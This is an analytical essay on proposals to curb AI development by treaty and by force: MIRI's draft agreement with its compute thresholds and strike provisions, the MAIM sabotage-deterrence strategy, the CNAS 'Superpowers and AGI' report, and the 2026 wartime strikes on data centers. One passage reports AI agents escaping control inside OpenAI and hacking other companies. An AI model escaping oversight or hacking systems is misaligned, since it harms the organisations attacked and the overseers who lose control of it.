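MIRI estimated how long 16 H100s would take to reach each threshold, assuming 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 peaks at about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and half that speed in practice:

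16 × 0.5 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

At that rate, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. On the more cautious assumption of 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would take about two and a half times as long.

| Threshold | What it limits | 8-bit, 50% of peak | 16-bit, 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Training without monitoring | 7.3 days | 18 days |
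| 10²³ FLOP | Further training of existing models | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | All new training | 2 years | 5 years |

The draft allows 16 chips on the grounds that a forbidden run would take two years, which is too long for most people. But the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could break the limit on existing models in 73 days. This gap is more serious, because some of those models are far more capable than anything the owner could train from scratch with 16 chips. More efficient training would also shorten the two-year wait. If efficiency tripled every year, after three years 16 H100s could match today's two-year run in less than a month.

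Yudkowsky wanted the ceiling on training compute to fall over the years. MIRI's proposed agreement sets no schedule for lowering it and instead relies partly on a research ban to slow algorithmic progress. The head of the agreement's technical body could lower the ceiling at once in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto, so either could block a lasting reduction.

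Both countries would also have to agree to any surprise inspection, so each could block inspections of its own secret sites. MIRI's draft borrows these inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this veto by letting the two countries run their own verification and use their intelligence services. Once the draft's council agreed to an inspection, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. No country would have to accept more than 20 surprise inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

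### Chips, exceptions and timing

MIRI's proposal would let the large clusters that Yudkowsky wanted to shut down keep running existing models. Owners would have to switch off their chips only if inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing. Governments would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and companies would need permission to transfer one. But MIRI decided against a formal register of every powerful chip and sale, because it expects few chips to be unaccounted for once governments have found the larger clusters. Governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of loose chips.

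The draft also allows more exceptions. The technical body could permit member countries to carry out runs above the ceiling for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. Military and intelligence data centers would remain under the ban but could have less intrusive inspections. MIRI acknowledges that different treatment could make the agreement look unfair.

Governments would look for the largest clusters first. They would register those with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The smallest covered clusters, with just over 16, could take two years. Each deadline closely matches the time a cluster of that size would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP: 1.2 days, 12 days, 117 days and two years. The idea is sensible, but it conflicts with Article V of the agreement, which gives countries 120 days to declare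 every cluster above the limit. The timetable also leaves time to break the lower limit on existing models, which 100 H100s could do in 12 days. Satellites could not reliably find the smaller clusters.

The draft describes a possible six-stage route to the agreement. In the first two stages, the United States and China would promise not to launch AI cyberattacks on each other's critical infrastructure, exchange confidential information about their systems and announce large training runs in advance. They would then negotiate limits and test verification methods before the full agreement came into force. In the fifth stage, researchers would work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power, and in the sixth, the world would build superintelligence safely.

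Yudkowsky gave no test for ending the moratorium. MIRI suggests several conditions, including a years-long record of successful alignment research, scientific agreement that the methods work, and a single AI project under global monitoring. MIRI thinks a pause of about five years might reduce the risk considerably but might not be enough.

Under a staged approach, governments have to do little at first, but the process takes time. Scher warned in his talk that a treaty might come too late, because chips would spread and AI systems might take over much of the research. He added that a government expecting inspectors in a year might use that year to build a secret data center. A slow, public approach to a treaty would give governments this kind of advance notice.

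### States that refuse

Countries outside the agreement generally could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They could still rent computing power in member countries, under monitoring, though MIRI leaves room to forbid that too. Scher suggested treating countries that persisted with dangerous AI development as pariahs, like North Korea. Members could keep their data centers and continue to use AI, which gives countries a practical reason to join that Yudkowsky did not offer in TIME.

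The main text of the draft says vaguely that if sanctions fail, countries could turn to "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede ASI development" (ASI means artificial superintelligence). The appendix is much more explicit, with Article XII permitting cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". MIRI's commentary mentions narrowly targeted airstrikes.

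A member could take such action if it had credible evidence that someone was trying, or about to try, to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. It would normally have to try sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but could skip these steps in an emergency. It would have to limit harm to civilians, explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat was gone. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

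Yudkowsky's essay lacked these restraints, but two other provisions weaken them. Article II treats any unauthorized AI development beyond the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP, and training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that much. A similar unauthorized run would therefore count as an attempt, even if its developers only wanted a better chatbot. An airstrike would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacker would not have to prove what the developers intended.

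The Executive Council would judge an attack only after it happened, and would decide by consensus. As long as the United States and China were its only members, either could probably block a ruling against itself.

Article XII also goes further than Yudkowsky did in TIME. He wrote about bombing data centers in countries outside the agreement, whereas MIRI would allow attacks on members too. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, so if the United States bombed an illegal cluster in China, China would break the agreement by striking back. Neither country seems likely to keep such a promise. The legal argument for attacking members is somewhat stronger, though, because they would have agreed to Article XII in advance. MIRI appeals to the right of self-defense to justify attacks on other countries, and faces the same legal objections as Yudkowsky.

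A country could withdraw from the agreement after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Even after withdrawing, it would be open to attack if it tried to build superintelligence. The draft has no equivalent of Yudkowsky's statement that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. A footnote calls creating a superintelligence outside the agreement "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange", which is milder than his claim that extinction by AI would be worse than a nuclear exchange.

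### The book and its supplement

Yudkowsky and Soares were more direct in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that if a country is determined to go ahead, "the use of military force by signatory nations may be required." They would accept limited military action, or even a war if that country chose to escalate, because they think saving humanity justifies it.

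Both the supplement and the draft treat military force as necessary if other pressure fails, and both cite the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. The supplement openly accepts the risk of war, while the draft gives more attention to rules that might prevent one. Neither repeats the essay's passage about nuclear exchange, but a war with a nuclear power would still carry that risk.

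*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, 2026), written for the book's first anniversary, reports that the book was an instant bestseller. Its admirers ranged from the actor Whoopi Goldberg to Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Representative Brad Sherman had held it up in Congress in January. The argument had so reached people well outside the AI industry, but there was still no treaty, which was Yudkowsky's test of the book's success. Much of the anniversary piece is about AI agents that escaped control inside OpenAI and later hacked other companies. Those incidents may have done more than the book to make a slowdown popular.

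MIRI's researchers say they put Article XII in writing because a clear threat deters better, which was also Yudkowsky's reason for mentioning airstrikes in TIME. But the version they presented at a conference in 2026 leaves out the appendices, probably because they run to nearly 40 pages. Readers of that version learn that countries might "disrupt" a forbidden project, but would need the full paper to learn that this could mean bombing it.

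## Strikes on data centers in military strategy and in war, 2025–2026

MIRI's draft agreement allowed airstrikes only to enforce a ban that would also bind the countries sending the aircraft. In 2025 and 2026 some American strategists considered attacking data centers without any such ban, to stop a rival country from getting the most powerful AI first. In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centers in wars unrelated to superintelligence.

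### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. Some people in Washington wanted the government to build superintelligence in a crash program like the Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that other countries would attack such a project before it could succeed.

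Their argument, as Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, starts from the premise that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival seems about to develop superintelligence alone. The rival might use it to dominate them, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. The other powers therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to work as planned.

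Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return. Similarly, a state that expects its rivals to wreck its AI project should see little point in starting one. They think MAIM already describes relations between the AI superpowers, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

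A government would start by spying on the rival project. It could then interfere secretly, for example by having an insider tamper with the training data so that the model performed badly. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks to disable a data center's cooling or a nearby power station. Physical strikes on data centers would come next, though the authors think they will probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, the government could threaten targets unrelated to AI, which might lead to a wider war.

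The authors also considered a voluntary moratorium and rejected it, arguing that armed forces want some of the abilities it would forbid and that neither side could check whether the other had stopped. But they agreed with Yudkowsky that countries would break a treaty if nobody threatened force. The rest of their strategy is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and use AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. Countries could therefore continue large training runs, as long as their rivals did not see the runs as a bid for dominance.

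### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening a punishment so severe that no gain could make up for it. Sabotage mainly threatens the project itself. Suppose a project costs C, would be worth G if it succeeded, and has a chance s of being stopped by rivals. Sabotage then makes the project a bad bet only when:

s > 1 − C ÷ G

To deter a state from spending $100 billion on a project that would be worth $1 trillion, its rivals need more than a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. If superintelligence would be worth $10 trillion, they need more than 99 per cent. The risk of a wider war also makes the project less attractive, so the later steps on the list could help deter the state even if nobody took them. Rivals might also stop the project by sabotaging it, but they would have to do so again each time the state restarted it.

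Critics have objected that governments would not know when to act, because a "bid for dominance" is much harder to define than a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI systems that do AI research without people, because the systems' abilities might grow very quickly. But companies are automating research bit by bit, and two governments could easily disagree about which step went too far. The paper recommends that governments explain in advance what they would attack and how they would escalate, which is similar to Yudkowsky's advice that a coalition should warn Russia early. Advance warning would reduce misunderstandings about the rule, but a government would still have to judge whether a rival had broken it.

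To judge this, it would need to see what the rival was doing. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, says in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that nuclear weapons require enrichment plants and leave traces of radiation, while AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which exist in dozens of places around the world. Stokes, whose report CNAS published in 2026, also warns that AGI might not arrive at one identifiable moment or be visible to outsiders.

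The largest projects would at least be hard to hide. *Data Center Warfare*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, estimates that a single training run could soon need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. That is about a hundred times the size at which satellites reliably detect a data center. But satellite images cannot show whether a new training method has suddenly made the chips inside far more useful. The MAIM strategy relies on spies and hackers for that information, and any government that thought its rival's spies were good would try to hide its best ideas from them.

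A state could also protect its project by spreading it over many sites or putting it underground. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. It would also cost far more and be difficult to cool, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. This is a good answer if the state is in a hurry, but less convincing if it starts building years before its rivals become worried or can train a model across many small clusters.

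The biggest danger is that a frightened government might attack too early. If it believed that a rival's AI would end its independence, it might accept even some risk of nuclear war to prevent that. The leading country could make this less likely by committing not to threaten its rivals' survival, even if it built very powerful AI. Such a promise is difficult to verify, but so is a promise not to build the AI at all.

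### Planning to stop China

On 27 August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defense think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report on the same rivalry. In it, Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, assumes that AGI already exists or soon will, and asks how it would affect competition between the United States and China. He does not predict whether anyone will build it.

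Stokes divides this competition into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one comes close to building it, only one has it, and finally both have it. The idea of attacking China arises if China gets close first, perhaps through a surprise breakthrough, or has AGI when the United States does not. Stokes recommends that the US government run a scenario exercise, a kind of war game, to work out when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project.

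The executive summary does not mention strikes, but news outlets quoted passages that do. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as saying that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." Stokes also discusses sabotage by infiltrators and cyberattack, and thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Before any strike, officials would have to choose the sites and weapons and consider whether the attack would start a general war. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), reports that Stokes told an online event on 3 September that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

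In *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, the French technology site Developpez.com quotes Stokes as saying that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. He also warns that bombing would cross a line that neither country has crossed in its relations with the other. He is not sure that China is racing for AGI. He thinks AGI matters less to Chinese developers than to Silicon Valley, and that this may never change.

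According to Stokes, AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. The country that built it would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at an acceptable cost, which might sometimes be impossible. This considerably weakens the case for a preventive strike, because the United States could start a war to deny China an advantage that China might never have gained.

The scenario exercise is one of nine recommendations, which also include setting up diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI and finding a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a collection of its work on China and AI, includes an article in which Stokes and Daniel Remler urge President Trump to discuss military AI with China's leader, Xi Jinping. They want measures that would prevent accidents without holding back military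 innovation too much. Trump and Xi later discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and told their officials to arrange further talks.

### Who the threat would protect

Yudkowsky supported bombing data centers only if the countries doing the bombing had given up large training runs themselves. Neither of the later strategies requires the attacking country to give them up.

| | Yudkowsky, 2023 | MAIM, 2025 | Stokes, 2026 |
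|---|---|---|---|
| Who might attack | A coalition that has banned large training runs | Any rival that feels threatened | The United States |
| What might lead to an attack | A large GPU cluster outside the ban | A bid for AI dominance | China having AGI or being close to it |
| What the attacker could still build | No large new models | Anything short of a bid for dominance | AGI |
| Main danger | Human extinction | Domination by one state, or loss of control | Loss of power to China, with loss of control as a further risk |

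Under MAIM, China would have the same reason to sabotage an American bid for dominance as the United States would have to sabotage a Chinese one. "Superintelligence Strategy" uses this to argue against an American crash program. Each country would be protecting its own security, but this could still restrain both to some degree.

Stokes plans mainly for an American response to a Chinese lead. He lists loss of control as one of five ways AGI could affect the balance of power, alongside economic growth, influence over information, military abilities and political effects. For Yudkowsky, loss of control outweighs everything else. The difference is clearest in Stokes's recommendation that the United States prepare to copy or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. From Yudkowsky's point of view, this would only give a second country the means to kill everyone.

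The difference in purpose also changes how much risk a government should accept. Yudkowsky would tolerate some chance of nuclear war because he thought the alternative was the death of everyone on Earth. That argument does not apply if China's AGI would leave nearly everyone alive but make the United States less powerful. Fear of losing influence is a much weaker reason to run even a small risk of nuclear war.

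China would also find such an attack harder to accept than one by Yudkowsky's coalition. The coalition would have closed its own large clusters first, whereas American companies would still be trying to build AGI. Chinese leaders would reasonably conclude that giving in meant falling behind, and they would have more reason to hide their data centers or retaliate.

### The reaction in 2026

Stokes's critics mostly treated his proposal as dangerous foreign policy. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, warned that strikes on China could start a war between two nuclear powers. He said it would be extremely reckless to attack data centers over how China might use them. Vice had raised a similar objection to Yudkowsky in 2023, but much of the debate over his proposal was about whether he had called for violence and whether someone might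 act on his words.

The press treated Stokes, a defense expert, little better than it had treated Yudkowsky. The German technology site WinFuture called his idea crazy in the headline of *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026). Futurism had concluded in 2023 that Yudkowsky might be worth listening to, but in 2026 its writer Wilkins sarcastically called Stokes's idea "brilliant" and recalled that Yudkowsky had also suggested bombing data centers.

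Chinese outlets had more reason to object to Stokes, who wrote specifically about China, than to Yudkowsky, who had included China in his imaginary coalition and used Russia as the country to bomb. Guancha accused Stokes of using a technology that does not yet exist as an excuse to attack civilian infrastructure. It acknowledged that a think-tank report is not a government decision, but said that discussing such attacks openly would itself do harm. According to WinFuture, Chinese state media compared armed attacks on civilian data centers to terrorism.

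Stokes recommended rehearsing the decision, with strikes as one option, but some of the coverage overstated this. In their headlines, Guancha claimed that the think tank had proposed an attack, and WinFuture that it had advised the United States to bomb. A forum user wrongly accused the press of inventing quotations after searching the online version of the report, which contains only the summary and introduction, and finding no mention of bombing.

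By 2026, the idea of bombing data centers had become respectable enough for a well-known defense think tank to publish it. Yudkowsky may have made the idea more familiar, but Stokes had a closer model in the early nuclear age. He compared the task with that of officials who learned how nuclear weapons worked and then considered what this meant for policy. American strategists had discussed preventive strikes on Soviet and Chinese nuclear programs decades before anyone proposed one on a data center.

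### Data centers in the Iran war

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States began its new bombing campaign against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes damage to the buildings and the power supply, and water damage from fire-suppression systems. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

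Six months after the attack, Amazon announced that it could not restore access to data and services that customers had kept only at two of the sites. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach, as Connor Martin recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026).

Analysts told The Washington Times (2026) that both the United States and Iran had attacked data centers. Early in the war, one strike hit an Iranian center that handled banking transactions and was reportedly the main means of paying the Revolutionary Guard. Such an attack targets an enemy's finances and would make sense even if the center held no AI chips.

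Iran also tried to deter attacks by threatening data centers. It reportedly threatened to hit Stargate UAE, an AI campus planned in the Emirates, if the United States bombed Iran's electricity grid. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed. The cost of insuring such sites in the Gulf has risen, and the Emirates were reportedly reviewing their plans for the campus, which was originally supposed to cover ten square miles.

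This is some evidence that the threat of attack can slow the construction of AI data centers. But the Emirates want to sell computing power to foreign companies, which can choose a safer country. A government that wanted superintelligence for its own defense would not have to reassure customers, and might respond by adding air defenses or building underground.

### The attacks on Yandex

In early October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three data centers owned by Yandex, a company often compared to Google. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centers, which Russia had called a "forced digital detox." The attacks caused severe disruption across Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. People had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around, because many everyday services depend on Yandex. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, suggested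 that the strikes had also reduced activity by automated social media accounts, but others soon disputed this.

The sites also housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on Nvidia A100s, an older American AI chip. Russia cannot easily replace these chips because of export controls, so Martin expects the strikes to set back Russian AI work, though he thinks they will hardly affect the worldwide race. A Russian university aligned with the government estimates that the country is three to five years behind the United States and China in AI.

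When Yandex introduced the supercomputers in 2021, they had roughly 3,700 A100s between them, equivalent to about 1,200 H100s by peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Together they could have reached 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, in less than a month. But they had only about one per cent of the capacity of a cluster of 100,000 H100s, and the Modern War Institute notes that companies already train on larger clusters than that.

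The following week Ukraine hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building. Each side was by then attacking the other's data centers, a form of escalation, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Russia had not lost anything it considered vital, as was also the case after Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers in 2025.

### What it would take to stop a training run

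An attack on a cloud data center immediately disrupts services that people are using, while an attack on a training run mostly delays the developer. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training so they can resume after a fault. If they keep a recent copy at another site, an airstrike may destroy the chips but only a few hours or days of progress. If training has already finished, the developer can run the model elsewhere on far fewer chips than training required.

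In another respect, training is easier to stop than a cloud service. Amazon's customers could move because their work fitted into spare capacity in other regions. A developer that lost a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have trouble finding another, since few exist and their owners are usually using them. The length of the delay would depend on whether the developer could buy new chips. Russia is poorly placed to buy them, but the United States gets the world's chip designers to prioritize its orders, and China is building its own supply chain.

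The wars also did not test whether the threat of strikes would deter a country from developing AI, because none of the attackers was trying to stop a training run. Iran wanted to hurt the United States and its partners, and Ukraine wanted to answer Russian attacks. Neither had told its enemy to stop developing AI or promised to leave the data centers alone if it complied.

Ukraine's strike on the unfinished Sberbank data center came closest to what Yudkowsky described, because he wanted a coalition to act while a cluster was still under construction. An unfinished data center holds no trained model its owners could have copied. But Ukraine had already been fighting Russia for more than four years, so it did not need to prove what Sberbank would do with the building or decide whether stopping it was worth a war.
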